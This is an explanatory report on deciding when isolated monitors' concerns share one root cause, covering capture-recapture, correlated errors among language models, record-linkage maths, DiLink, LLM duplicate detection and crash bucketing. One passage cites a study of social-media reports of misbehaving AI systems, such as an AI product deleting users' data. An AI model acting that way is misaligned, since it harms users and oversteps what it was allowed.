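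The audits by Tu and colleagues show how much different models can add to each other's findings. Human experts had already corrected 17 of the 50 BIXBench tasks, and the researchers divided those corrections into 24 issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of them exactly, while all five models together identified 20. If their successes had been independent, models with the same individual scores would have found about 23, so overlap reduced the total by about three.

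The extra models were cheap to run, adding $8.40 to the $5.98 for Claude Opus 4.6, but they also added 317 findings to read, about 45 for each additional known issue. Requiring models to agree would have reduced the reading but lost much of the benefit. Only 15 issues had support from two or more models, and 11 from three or more, which is fewer than the best model found alone.

### Estimating what nobody has found

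Two independent investigators can provide an estimate of how many faults both have missed, which a single investigator can't. The method is called *capture-recapture*, and ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later check what share of a new catch has marks.

Suppose one monitor finds 20 faults in a system and another finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second monitor has found 10 of the first monitor's 20 faults, so it seems to detect about half of all faults. If its 15 faults are half of the total, the system has about 30:

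20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the monitors have found 25 different faults, so about five remain. A company that removed every overlap between its monitors could not make this estimate.

The calculation requires the monitors to find faults independently, and shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose both monitors read only logs, and the system has another 20 faults that leave no trace in them. The true total is now 50, but the monitors find the same faults as before, so the estimate is still 30. The problem is milder when both monitors tend to find the easy faults. If they had 12 faults in common instead of 10, the estimate would fall to 25, even if the true total were 30.

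By contrast, monitors that specialise in different areas find few faults in common, which makes the estimate too high. Missed links also raise the estimate. If the company fails to link the duplicate reports of two of the ten shared faults, it will count eight in common and estimate 37.5 faults instead of 30. False merges increase the apparent overlap and lower the estimate.

The BIXBench audits offer a rough check, because the experts' 24 issues are known. The five models found 20 of them, of which five were found by only one model and four by exactly two. A common extension of capture-recapture to several searchers estimates the number still missing as the square of the number found once, divided by twice the number found twice. This gives 25/8, or about three, when the models had missed four. The estimate is reasonably close, and it is low, as expected if the models share blind spots.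 But the counts are so small that if a second model had found just one of the five issues found once, the estimate would have fallen to 1.6.

### How much agreement is worth

Two investigators who agree are more likely to be right than one alone, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. A simple formula shows how quickly the benefit shrinks. Suppose *n* monitors each estimate some quantity, such as the probability that a credential is the cause of an outage. Their errors are equally large on average, and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always match. The variance of the average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n* times that of a single monitor. The average is therefore only as reliable as the average of

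*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent monitors. Five monitors with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5. Adding more of them helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 1.7 in this case.

Several recent measurements suggest that correlations between language models are high. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

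Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Buying the best model from each company may therefore provide less independent judgement than a buyer would hope.

Part of the agreement may come from errors in the questions. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer will appear to share a mistake, and accurate models will do this most often. Tu and colleagues cite several audits that found such errors in widely used tests. These errors probably don't explain all the agreement, but they could exaggerate both the overall figure and the effect of accuracy.

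*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still closer agreement among 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority answer of all 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. The paper attributes the poor result of voting to shared errors, but weaker models outvoting stronger ones could also have contributed.

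The formula applies directly to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the human figures come from earlier research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since every forecaster will miss an event that nobody could have predicted.

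None of these studies tested models investigating faults in a live system, where tools and evidence may matter more than the model's training. Two copies of a model could often disagree if they read different logs, and two different models could make the same mistake if they read the same misleading log. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI agents that do safety research. Agents with the same weights and methods produce results with correlated uncertainties, so the results are difficult to combine into an overall judgement.

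Correlated errors can make agreement between investigators much less reliable. Suppose two investigators are each right 80% of the time, and there are three wrong causes they could choose. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong cause about 1.3% of the time, so an agreed answer is wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that in those cases they choose the same cause 60% of the time, as the models did in the smaller set that Kim and colleagues studied. They are then both right 70% of the time and agree on a wrong cause 6% of the time, so an agreed answer is wrong about 8% of the time. Agreement is still useful, since either investigator alone would be wrong 20% of the time, but someone who treated the two as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about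 four.

### When to pay for a second investigation

The decision comes down to four quantities. Let *q* be the probability that the first conclusion is wrong, and *r* the probability that a second investigation would expose the error. Let *L* be the loss from acting on a wrong conclusion, and *c* the cost of the second investigation, including the time needed to read its report and settle any disagreement. The second investigation is worth paying for when

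*qrL* > *c*

If the first investigator is wrong 20% of the time and the second would expose 80% of those errors, the loss has to be more than about six times the cost of the second investigation to justify it. If the second would expose only half of the errors, the loss has to be more than ten times the cost. When the two have the same blind spot, *r* is close to zero and hardly any loss is large enough to justify a second investigation.

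A quick test of the first conclusion can make the second investigation unnecessary. In the invented example, an investigator who suspects the expired credential can renew it and watch whether the services recover. If seven services recover within a minute, *q* is very small for the credential fault, and the pictures that still don't open show that there is another fault to investigate. But no quick repair would show whether an investigator is right to conclude that an attacker has stolen customers' data and recommend closing the payments service for a day. Closing it would be expensive if the conclusion were wrong, and ignoring a real theft would be worse.

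Giving the first investigator better evidence may also help more than adding another investigator. Tu and colleagues audited a second test, ScienceAgentBench, in which the models had found 12 errors that the test's creators confirmed. When the models saw only the test materials, all five together identified 11 of the 12 errors for $22.72. Claude Opus 4.6 alone identified 11 for $10.94 when it could also see programs that AI agents had written while attempting the tasks. These scores make the method look better than it is because the 12 errors came from the researchers' own audits. On BIXBench, where the extra material was only a summary of each attempt, adding it helped some models and made others worse.

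If the company needs a second investigation, it should choose an investigator that is likely to make different mistakes. Given the *AuditBench* result, a different tool or source of evidence is probably a safer choice than another model reading the same logs. A person may also add more than another model. In the BIXBench audits, all five models missed an ambiguous definition that the human experts had corrected, while the experts missed that one task's reference solution silently left out two samples, which all five models noticed. The second investigator should not see the first one's conclusion until it has reached its own, so that it doesn't start from the same wrong guess.

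Accidental duplicates usually fail this test. They start before anyone knows how doubtful the first conclusion is, and monitors that are copies of one model are likely to make the same errors. A sensible rule is to stop duplicate investigations by default, and to order a second one when a mistake would have serious consequences, no simple check could reveal it, and an investigator with different evidence or methods is available.

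## Testing whether two concerns share a root cause

To stop a duplicate investigation, someone first has to decide that two concerns come from one fault. Usually neither investigator has found the fault yet, so the evidence is indirect. In the invented example, sign-in fails at 10:01 and card payments fail at 10:02. An expired credential would explain both, but so would a network failure or two unrelated faults. A useful test combines several weak clues into a probability, then compares the likely harm of linking the concerns with the likely harm of keeping them apart.

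### The evidence and how it can mislead

Concerns that begin close together are more likely to share a fault, but this evidence is weaker in a busy system. If a company's monitors record one concern a minute, any concern will have about ten others within five minutes of it by chance. Some alarms also coincide regularly without any fault. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a large internet company where planned night-time restarts set off a surge of alarms every day. Other alarms stayed on permanently because their limits were too sensitive. To find the permanent ones, the researchers added an artificial alarm that fires every minute and looked for real alarms that often occurred alongside it.

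Concerns that share a root cause can also begin hours apart. According to Ghosh and colleagues, about one in ten pairs of reports that Microsoft's engineers linked by hand arrived more than four hours apart.

Two services that share a database, machine or credential can both fail when it fails. But nearly every service uses the company's network, so a shared network is weak evidence of a shared cause. A single service can also have two faults at once, like the picture service in the example, which had an expired credential and a failing disk. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected social media posts about misbehaving AI systems, faced a similar problem. It merged groups of posts within 60 days if they named the same AI product and the same type of action, such as Claude deleting data, and had similar enough wording. Two users of one product could easily lose data through separate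 mistakes, and the study acknowledges that it may have merged distinct incidents.

A recent change that affected both services, such as a software release, is often the best lead. But in a large system something has nearly always changed recently, and the change may only have exposed an older fault. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (Mysore, 2026) describes a company whose virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical ones) could no longer move between hosts after an upgrade. Two years earlier, a maintenance script had marked a host as about to restart, and a product defect then made the host stop saving changes to its settings on disk. The host didn't restart until the upgrade, when it lost two years of changes. Engineers spent more than a month finding the defect. Linking the resulting concerns to the upgrade would have identified what triggered the failure, but not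 the underlying defect.

A dependency map can show that one failing service relies on another, or that both rely on a third. Such maps are often incomplete, and a short distance between two services can be weak evidence that their failures share a cause. Microsoft's map of 610 services has about nine dependencies per service, so three steps could in principle reach every service, although overlapping routes mean they reach fewer in practice. Ghosh and colleagues filled gaps in the map by adding a dependency wherever engineers had linked reports from two services in the past. This improved their results, but an old false merge could then make a new one more likely.

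Similar error messages can have different causes. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists two kinds of failure in a Microsoft email service that left messages stuck in the submission queue for a long time. In one, a customer had entered an invalid setting, and in the other, a network problem had made the authentication service unreachable. One fault can also produce messages with no words in common. *Contrastive Learning for Correlating Network Incidents* (2025) compares the raw measurements from each incident instead of text, though unrelated faults can also produce similar measurements.

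Finally, many systems give each user's request an identifier and pass it from service to service. If the identifier of a failed payment also appears in the sign-in service's error log, the two failures probably belong together. The evidence is much weaker when an identifier is common. Mysore found that session identifiers and task numbers used across a whole system appeared alongside nearly everything else, so they looked like the root of every fault. Her system, LOGOS, removes them before tracing how a failure spread.

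The more common an identifier is, the weaker the evidence it provides that two concerns share a fault. If an identifier appears in half of all concerns, two unrelated concerns will both contain it about a quarter of the time, so finding it in both can raise the odds of a shared fault by a factor of at most four. An identifier that appears in 1% of concerns could raise them by a factor of up to 10,000. But a rule that discards common identifiers may also discard the real cause, which could be a credential that every service uses.

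### Combining the evidence

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method for deciding whether records in two files describe the same person. The method can also help decide whether two concerns share a root cause. It gives each piece of evidence a *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the evidence appears in matching pairs divided by how often it appears in non-matching pairs. Multiplying the odds of a match by this ratio gives the updated odds.

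Suppose 2% of pairs of concerns recorded within four hours of each other share a fault. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the odds that a particular pair shares one are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. An engineer then compares the sign-in and payments concerns and finds three pieces of evidence. The frequencies below are invented, but a company could estimate its own from past incidents.

| Evidence | Pairs that share a fault | Other pairs | Likelihood ratio |
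|---|---|---|---|
| The same change affected both services just before the concerns began | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| The concerns began within two minutes of each other | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Both error messages mention a failed login | 40% | 10% | 4 |

Multiplying everything together gives the odds of a shared fault:

(1/49) × 30 × 14 × 4 ≈ 34

Odds of 34 to 1 are a probability of about 97%, but this calculation assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent, both among pairs that share a fault and among pairs that don't. The onset times and the shared change aren't independent here. If both concerns began just after the credential expired, they must have begun close together, so the onset times add little to the evidence from the shared change. Leaving out the factor of 14 for onset times gives odds of about 2.4 to 1, or a probability of 71%.

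Leaving out onset time completely may be too cautious. The correct ratio for it is the one among pairs that already share a recent change. If that ratio were 5, the probability would be about 92%. A company with few past incidents may not be able to estimate the ratio well, in which case 71% is the safer figure.

Missing evidence also changes the odds. If the two error messages did not both mention a login, the ratio would be 60% divided by 90%, or about 0.67, and the odds would fall by a third.

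The starting probability matters as much as the evidence, and it changes during an outage. In the invented example, 28 of the 36 pairs share a fault, so a starting probability of 2% would be far too low. A company could raise the starting probability whenever many concerns arrive at once, but it would then have to avoid counting the same burst again as evidence from onset times.

### When to link

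The probability at which a company should link two concerns depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that they share a fault, *F* the cost of a false merge and *M* the cost of a missed link. Linking them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving them separate has an expected cost of *pM*. Linking is cheaper when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a false merge is ten times as bad as a missed link, the threshold for linking is 10/11, or about 91%. The engineer should then link the sign-in and payments concerns at 97% but not at 71%, so the decision depends on whether the engineer noticed that two pieces of evidence overlapped.

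A company can lower the threshold by making false merges less harmful. It could pause the payments investigation instead of closing it, and resume if payments are still failing after someone repairs sign-in. If a false merge then did only twice as much harm as a missed link, the threshold would be 67%, and even the lower estimate would justify a link.

Fellegi and Sunter also allowed a third decision, setting a doubtful pair aside for a person to check. Suppose a check is always right and costs a fifth as much as a missed link. With false merges ten times as costly as missed links, checking has the lowest expected cost whenever *p* is between 20% and 98%. The company should therefore check the pair even at 97%, because a 3% risk of a false merge has a higher expected cost than the check.

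### How DiLink compares reports

DiLink, the model that Ghosh and colleagues built for Microsoft, learns from past links how to weigh the evidence. It dates from 2024 and uses reports from 2022, so it belongs to an older generation of methods, but its tests were unusually large. The model represents each report as a *vector*, or list of numbers, and places reports that are likely to share a fault close together. It works in five steps:

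1. One part of the model converts the report's text into a vector. It uses the title and details such as the region and machine, along with the responsible team, the monitor that raised the alarm and the type of failure.
2. Another part finds the service on the dependency map, takes the services up to three steps away and converts this neighbourhood into a second vector.
3. The model rotates the text vectors so that they line up with the map vectors. This is necessary because separate networks produced them, so the same position in the two lists can mean different things.
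4. Further layers combine the two vectors into one.
5. When a new report arrives, the model measures the distance between its vector and the vector of every report from the previous four hours. It suggests a link wherever the distance is below a fixed limit.

The third step uses *orthogonal Procrustes*. Let the rows of *S* be the text vectors for a batch of reports and the rows of *G* their map vectors. The technique finds the orthogonal matrix *R* (a rotation or reflection) closest to *S*ᵀ*G*, and the model then replaces *S* with *SR*. This preserves the distances between the text vectors but changes their directions to better match the map. Joining the two sets of vectors without this step gave worse results than using the text alone.

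The researchers trained DiLink as a *Siamese network*, in which identical copies of one network process the reports being compared. They used more than a million sets of three reports, each with a starting report, one that engineers had linked to it and one that they had not. If *d*₁ is the distance to the linked report, *d*₂ the distance to the other and *m* a fixed margin, the training penalty is

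max(*d*₁ − *d*₂ + *m*, 0)

With a margin of 1, a linked report at distance 0.4 and an unrelated report at distance 0.9 give a penalty of 0.5. The penalty is zero only when the unrelated report is at least 1 farther away than the linked one. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty over all the sets.

The researchers trained the model on reports from January to September 2022 and tested it on reports from October to December, using five test sets of about 40,000 pairs each. They measured *precision*, the share of suggested links that were correct, and *recall*, the share of true links that the model found. The *F1 score* combines the two and is high only when both are high.

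The table compares the F1 scores of DiLink, a text-only model, and LiDAR, an earlier method that scores text and dependencies separately and then averages the scores. For DiLink, each row gives the best score of three versions.

| Source of the two reports | Text only | LiDAR | DiLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.825 | 0.834 | 0.963 |
| The same service | 0.736 | 0.722 | 0.978 |
| Different services in one product group | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.963 |
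| Different product groups | 0.745 | 0.803 | 0.955 |

The results for links between different product groups matter most for isolated monitors, because teams in different groups are least likely to know about each other's work. The text-only model found 67% of these links, LiDAR found 81% and the best version of DiLink found 97%. This fits the researchers' explanation that the map supplies connections missing from the text.

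The explanation fits less well for pairs from the same service, where DiLink gained the most. Two reports from one service have the same neighbourhood on the map, so the map alone can't show whether they share a fault. The combined model may have learned to process the text differently for each kind of service. Such a large gain needs an independent check, but outsiders can't make one because the data are confidential.

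Missing links in Microsoft's records also affect DiLink's scores. Engineers don't have time to record every link during an outage, so some pairs labelled unrelated may have shared a fault. If DiLink linked those pairs, its correct predictions would count as errors.

### Why an F1 score of 0.96 can mislead

For every linked pair, the researchers chose one unrelated report from the same four hours, so about half of the pairs in each test set shared a fault. In live use, DiLink compares a new report with every other report from the past four hours, and most of those comparisons involve unrelated faults.

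DiLink's best version had a reported precision of 96.8% and recall of 95.9%. With equal numbers of linked and unrelated pairs, these figures imply that it wrongly linked about 3.2% of the unrelated ones. If only 1% of real pairs share a fault, then at the same error rates, DiLink would find 96 of the 100 true links in 10,000 pairs, but it would also link about 314 of the 9,900 unrelated pairs. Only about 23% of its suggestions would be correct.

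The next table repeats the calculation for other rates. The first row is from the paper. The other rows are estimates that assume each method makes errors at the same rate in live use as in the tests.

| Share of pairs with a common fault | DiLink's precision | LiDAR's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the tests) | 97% | 74% |
| 10% | 77% | 24% |
| 1% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% |

*Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for models that sort software bugs by severity. The test set was balanced, but only 6.6% of the bugs in the full collection were trivial. With the real proportions, an estimated 24% of the bugs that one model labelled trivial would really be trivial. According to the paper, only a test on a realistic mix could confirm this estimate.

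DiLink could still be useful at 23% precision, because it only suggests links and engineers accept or reject them. Reading four suggestions to find one real connection may be worthwhile during a serious outage, but merging concerns automatically at that precision would hide many faults. A stricter distance limit would raise precision and lower recall, though the published results don't show by how much. To reach 90% precision when 1% of pairs share a fault, DiLink would have to make about one-thirtieth as many false links without missing any more true ones.

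Ghosh and colleagues were still deploying DiLink when they wrote the paper, so they had no results from live use. Such results are rare in related work too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented an approach or tool for monitoring machine-learning systems, and only nine had evaluated theirs in live production.

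### Asking a language model

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used large language models to compare concerns. These models can match differently worded descriptions that mean the same thing, and they don't need thousands of past links for training.

*TickIt* (2025) describes a system that has handled customer complaints at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service, since August 2024. A language model summarises the problem in each serious complaint and names the product involved. A second model converts the summary into a vector, and the system finds the most similar open complaint. If the similarity is above 0.88, the system links the two and rewrites the shared description to cover both.

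TickIt achieved an F1 score of 0.879 on data in which 14.7% of the complaints were duplicates, a more realistic mix than DiLink's. The score measures whether each complaint ended up in the right group, so it isn't directly comparable with DiLink's score for pairs. According to the paper, the system can also wrongly combine complaints that have the same symptoms but different causes. This is a serious weakness for finding root causes, because customers describe symptoms and seldom know the cause.

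Another approach is to ask a language model which old incident has the same root cause as a new one. *Diagnosing and Resolving Cloud Platform Instability with Multi-modal RAG LLMs* (2025) does this by giving the model descriptions of the new incident and many old ones. A prompt like this needs to allow the answer "none of them", or the model may choose the closest match even when the fault is new.

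In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) test how well AI agents find software bugs. To decide whether two reports describe the same bug, they give both to a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ask whether fixing the root cause of either one would also fix the other.

Asking the language model this about every pair would take a lot of compute, so a filter first removes pairs that have little in common. It uses six measures of similarity, including whether the reports refer to the same lines of code, use similar wording or mention the same functions. A pair goes to the model if it scores high enough on any one measure. Words that appear in many reports count for less, so common identifiers are less likely to make unrelated reports look similar.

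The test used 307 reports from three software projects. Pairing reports within each project gave 17,177 pairs, of which experts had confirmed 67 (about 0.4%) as matches. The filter passed 2.7% of the pairs, including all 67 matches. Over five runs, the language model averaged 98.8% precision and 97.6% recall, with at most one false match per run. At the false-link rate implied by its own tests, DiLink would have a precision of only about 11% on a collection with so few matches.

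The comparison favors PROBE's method because its task is easier. Its reports come from agents that have already examined the code, and each one names the faulty lines and explains what is wrong. A monitor that has just noticed failing payments doesn't have that much detail. The researchers also tuned the filter on some of the same projects, and 67 matches is a small sample. But the result suggests that a company should compare concerns again as its investigators learn more, because two that look unrelated at 10:05 may be traced to the same credential by 10:15.

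Results also vary between models. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) tested ten models on finding duplicates among 75 firmware bug reports, with instructions to count only bugs with the same root cause. The researchers confirmed two duplicate pairs. Using the simpler of two prompts, GPT-5.4 classified 91% of the reports correctly, but only 20% of its duplicate warnings were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no false warnings. Both found one of the two pairs on average. With so few duplicates, the comparison is unreliable. The researchers also looked for duplicates only among reports that at least one model had flagged, so they may have missed others. Still, the study shows that a model can have high accuracy but poor precision when duplicates are rare.

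Speed and cost limit how widely companies can use language models. At the company Yu and colleagues studied, more than 70% of systems averaged at least 200 alarms a minute. At that rate, comparing one new alarm with all those from the past four hours would take 48,000 comparisons. The researchers judged language models too slow and expensive for the first stage, so they used a small specialised model to remove the noise.

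### Repairing the suspected cause

Engineers can sometimes run the experiment that PROBE's question describes by repairing the suspected cause, or undoing the suspected change, and checking whether both concerns clear.

Suppose the probability that the sign-in and payments concerns share a fault is 71%. An engineer renews the credential, and sign-in recovers. If payments depend on the same credential, suppose they have a 90% chance of recovering within five minutes. If they have a separate fault, that chance is only 2%. The likelihood ratio is 45, so if payments recover in that time, the probability of a shared fault rises to about 99%. If they don't, it falls to about 20%.

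The engineer has to repair the cause that the two concerns might share. Suppose payments are failing because a database has stopped. Switching payments to a backup database would clear the payments concern but not the database concern, even though one failure caused the other. Repairing the original database would be the better test.

Two concerns can clear together without sharing a root cause. Restarting a machine may fix two unrelated problems, and rolling back a software release with twenty changes may remove two separate bugs. An intermittent fault may also happen to stop just as the other concern is fixed.

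A symptom can also outlast its cause. In the invented example, the email service would still have a backlog of unsent messages after someone renewed the credential, so the engineer should check whether new messages are going out rather than wait for the backlog to clear. Some damage lasts until someone repairs it separately. In the case Mysore describes, undoing the upgrade would not have restored the lost settings, so an engineer might have concluded that the upgrade had nothing to do with the failure.

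Making the repair in stages gives better evidence than making it all at once. If each service has its own copy of the credential, an engineer could renew the payments copy first and the sign-in copy five minutes later. Coincidence is unlikely if each service recovers just after its own renewal. If the suspected cause is a software change, the engineer could undo it on a random half of the machines and check whether both symptoms disappear there but continue on the others.

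AI agents that repair software can run similar experiments on a test copy of a program. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI agents for security work, describes one called SAN2PATCH. It proposes several causes for a vulnerability, revises them using failed runs of the program, and discards any that don't pass its checks. A test copy is often less useful for an outage because it may lack the live system's traffic, data or credentials.

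Testing a live system carries risks. Undoing a change may remove a security fix. Restarting a service can erase evidence an investigator needs, so engineers should save the logs first. Isolated monitors can also interfere with each other's tests. If the payments monitor restarts its service in the same minute as the sign-in monitor renews the credential, and payments recover, nobody can tell which action restored them.

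## Grouping many concerns into incidents

A test that compares two concerns only judges one pair at a time, so a company still has to group concerns into incidents, each with one investigation. There are two main ways to do this. The company can compute a *fingerprint* for each concern, a short value that tends to be the same for concerns with the same fault, and group the concerns whose fingerprints match. Or it can compare concerns in pairs, link the similar ones, and build groups from the links. Fingerprinting takes much less work, since 1,000 concerns need 1,000 fingerprints but almost 500,000 comparisons. Links can connect concerns that are similar without matching exactly, but a few false links can join many unrelated concerns.

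### Crash buckets at Microsoft

Windows Error Reporting is a Microsoft service that collects reports of crashes and other software failures. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes its first ten years. By the end of that period, about a billion computers were running its reporting software. The service sorts reports into *buckets*, ideally one for each bug.

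The user's computer computes the first fingerprint, called a bucket label, from the name, version and build time of the program that crashed, the same details for the component where the crash happened, and the position of the instruction that failed. Two computers that never communicate will produce the same label if the same instruction fails in the same version. For more than 90% of reports, Microsoft collects only the label. When programmers need more, the service requests a partial copy of the computer's memory, and its servers apply about 500 further rules to choose a better bucket. For example, they ignore some basic functions, such as those that copy memory, because these are never the root cause of a crash.

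Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020) gives the company's slang for two ways buckets can go wrong. In "bucket spray", one bug ends up in many buckets, often because the label includes something that changes from crash to crash, such as the time. The service files a bug automatically only when a bucket has collected enough reports, so a bug that causes tens of thousands of crashes a day can go unnoticed if each report gets its own bucket. In a "bucket bug", different bugs share a bucket. This happened when poorly organised error-handling code gave every unexpected error a label that identified the same function as the cause.

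Bucket spray was much more common. In a test version of Microsoft Office, Glerum and colleagues estimated that the share of reports in the wrong bucket ranged from 18% for Outlook to 37% for PowerPoint. They counted reports in a second bucket for a bug that already had one. They also counted every report that was alone in its bucket, because in their experience real bugs always recur. They call this an upper bound, but it could be too low, because they could recognise a second bucket only after a programmer had examined it and would have missed duplicates among the unexamined buckets.

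Glerum and colleagues were less worried about different bugs sharing a bucket, because once programmers fix the more common bug, reports of the other soon make up most of the bucket. Waiting for the second bug to show up this way works for crashes that recur on many computers, but a company can't rely on it for a fault that does lasting damage the first time, such as a failing disk.

A large bucket can also reveal a cause that no single report shows. In one set of crashes, 96% of the computers were running the same third-party device driver, far above its market share. Microsoft contacted the driver's maker, which found the bug in its own code.

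### Nine bugs and 57,000 "unique" crashes

A *fuzzer* is a program that looks for bugs in another program by feeding it huge numbers of random or altered inputs and recording which ones make it crash. One bug can produce thousands of crashing inputs, so researchers have used fingerprints to estimate how many bugs a fuzzer has found. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) checked two kinds of fingerprint against developers' later fixes.

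They ran two fuzzers repeatedly on an old version of cxxfilt, a small programming tool, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. They built 812 later versions of the tool, tried every input on every version and noted which change stopped each crash. If one fix stopped two crashes, they concluded both came from the same bug. They also inspected the changes by hand and split one that contained several separate fixes. Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs.

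The first fingerprint uses the program's route through its code. The fuzzer AFL counts a crash as unique if its route includes a step that no earlier crash included, or lacks one that all earlier crashes included. This method counted more than 6,300 "unique" crashes for each bug. The second fingerprint, a *stack hash*, uses the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. Hashing the three most recent functions gave 595 different values, or about 66 per bug.

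These totals are higher than a single run would produce, because the researchers pooled many runs and AFL compares crashes only within a run. Like an isolated monitor, each run could count a crash as new when another run had already found it. The overcount was still large within a single run, where one bug had about 46 stack hashes on average.

In addition, about 16% of the stack hashes matched more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared their hashes with crashes from other bugs, so someone who kept one crash per hash might have discarded all the evidence of that bug.

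The number of functions in the hash affects both errors. Suppose function A damages a piece of text and passes it to B, which passes it to C, and the program crashes in C. A hash of three functions identifies the bug correctly. A hash of five also includes the function that called A, so the bug gets a different value for each caller. A hash of two covers only B and C, so it merges this bug with any other that sends damaged text through B. A hash length that suits one bug may therefore be wrong for another.

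Klees and colleagues studied only one program this way and leave open whether others would give similar results. *Magma* (2020), a later set of tests for fuzzers, uses real programs with known bugs because fingerprints identify root causes poorly.

Monitors face the same difficulty because their first evidence is usually a symptom. "Card payments fail" and "invoices come out without totals" would give different fingerprints. If each monitor later finds that a login with the shared credential failed, a fingerprint based on that login would match for all eight credential concerns and exclude the disk concern. Monitors should recompute fingerprints as their evidence improves and keep the old values. Without the old values, a changed fingerprint can make an old fault seem to disappear and a new one seem to begin. Microsoft calls this "failure shift", and its engineers have wasted time looking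 for the recent change behind a supposedly new bug.

### How a few false links join everything

A company can group even crash reports by links instead of fingerprints. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Clustering Duplicate Crash Reports* (2012) describes ReBucket, a method that groups crashes by how similar their lists of running functions are, so a small difference doesn't have to put a crash in a new bucket.

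The simplest way to group concerns is to put all those connected by a chain of links into one incident. If A links to B and B links to C, all three go together, even if A and C have nothing in common. This is sometimes correct, as when a storage failure damages a database, which then stops an online shop from working, but a single false link is enough to merge two separate incidents.

Suppose 100 concerns arrive within a few hours, each caused by a different fault. They make 4,950 pairs. If the test wrongly links 3.2% of unrelated pairs, the rate implied by DiLink's results, it will produce about 158 false links. Each concern will be in about three of them, since it is paired with 99 others.

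Three false links per concern might seem likely to produce groups of about four. To see why the groups are much larger, assume that the false links fall at random. Let *c* be the average number of links per concern, and *S* the share of all concerns that belong to the largest group. A concern stays outside that group only if none of its links leads into it, which has a probability of about *e*^(−*cS*). The share of concerns outside the group is also 1 − *S*, so

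1 − *S* = *e*^(−*cS*)

With *c* at about 3.2, *S* is about 0.95. The method would put roughly 95 of the 100 unrelated concerns into one incident.

A very large group starts to form once *c*, the average number of false links per concern, rises above 1. This happens at a false-link rate of about 1% with 100 concerns, but at only 0.1% with 1,000. A test that works well on a quiet day may therefore fail during an alert storm. False links can also merge correct groups. Two incidents with ten concerns each have 100 pairs between them, so at a false-link rate of 3.2% there is a 96% chance that at least one false link will merge them.

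In practice, false links probably collect around vaguely described concerns rather than falling completely at random, so the formula is only a guide. But *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) reports the same effect in 961 failures of AI agents grouped by cause. Its method links failures, then checks each group as a whole. Without that check, the 505 groups collapsed into 23, one of which contained 650 of the failures.

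### Stopping the chains

One remedy is to add a concern to a group only if it links to several members. Suppose an incident has ten concerns and the test has a false-link rate of 3.2%. An unrelated concern has a 28% chance of linking to at least one of them, but only about 7 chances in a million of linking to at least half. In the invented example, say the test correctly links all eight credential concerns but also links the disk concern to the other picture concern by mistake. The disk concern links to only one of the eight, so the rule keeps it out.

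The figure of 7 in a million assumes that the errors are independent, but a concern that wrongly resembles one member of a group will often resemble others for the same reason. The rule can also exclude a concern that belongs in the group. If a fault spreads from storage to a database and then through several services, the report from the last service may link only to the report from the service before it.

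A company can also compare each new concern with one representative of each group, such as its most typical member. This takes one comparison per group, and a concern can't join just because it resembles an unusual member. But if the representative is a description that the company rewrites each time a concern joins, as TickIt does for customer complaints, the description could gradually become broad enough to fit almost anything.

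*Correlation clustering* considers all the links together and looks for the grouping that contradicts the fewest pair judgements. A link between two groups counts as a contradiction, and so does a missing link within a group. In the example with one false link, putting all nine concerns together contradicts seven judgements, because the disk has no link to seven of the others. Leaving the disk separate contradicts only one, the false link. A refinement gives confident judgements more weight than doubtful ones.

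Finding the best grouping exactly takes too long when there are many concerns, so programs use shortcuts. A simple one picks a concern at random, groups it with everything linked to it, removes that group and repeats. In the example, this gives the correct result seven times out of nine, failing only when it starts with one of the two picture concerns, which are falsely linked. Running it several times and keeping the grouping with the fewest contradictions makes failure unlikely. However, if the test linked the disk to five of the eight credential concerns, even the best grouping would put the disk with them, because leaving it out would contradict five judgements and including it would contradict only three.

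### Grouping the failures of AI agents

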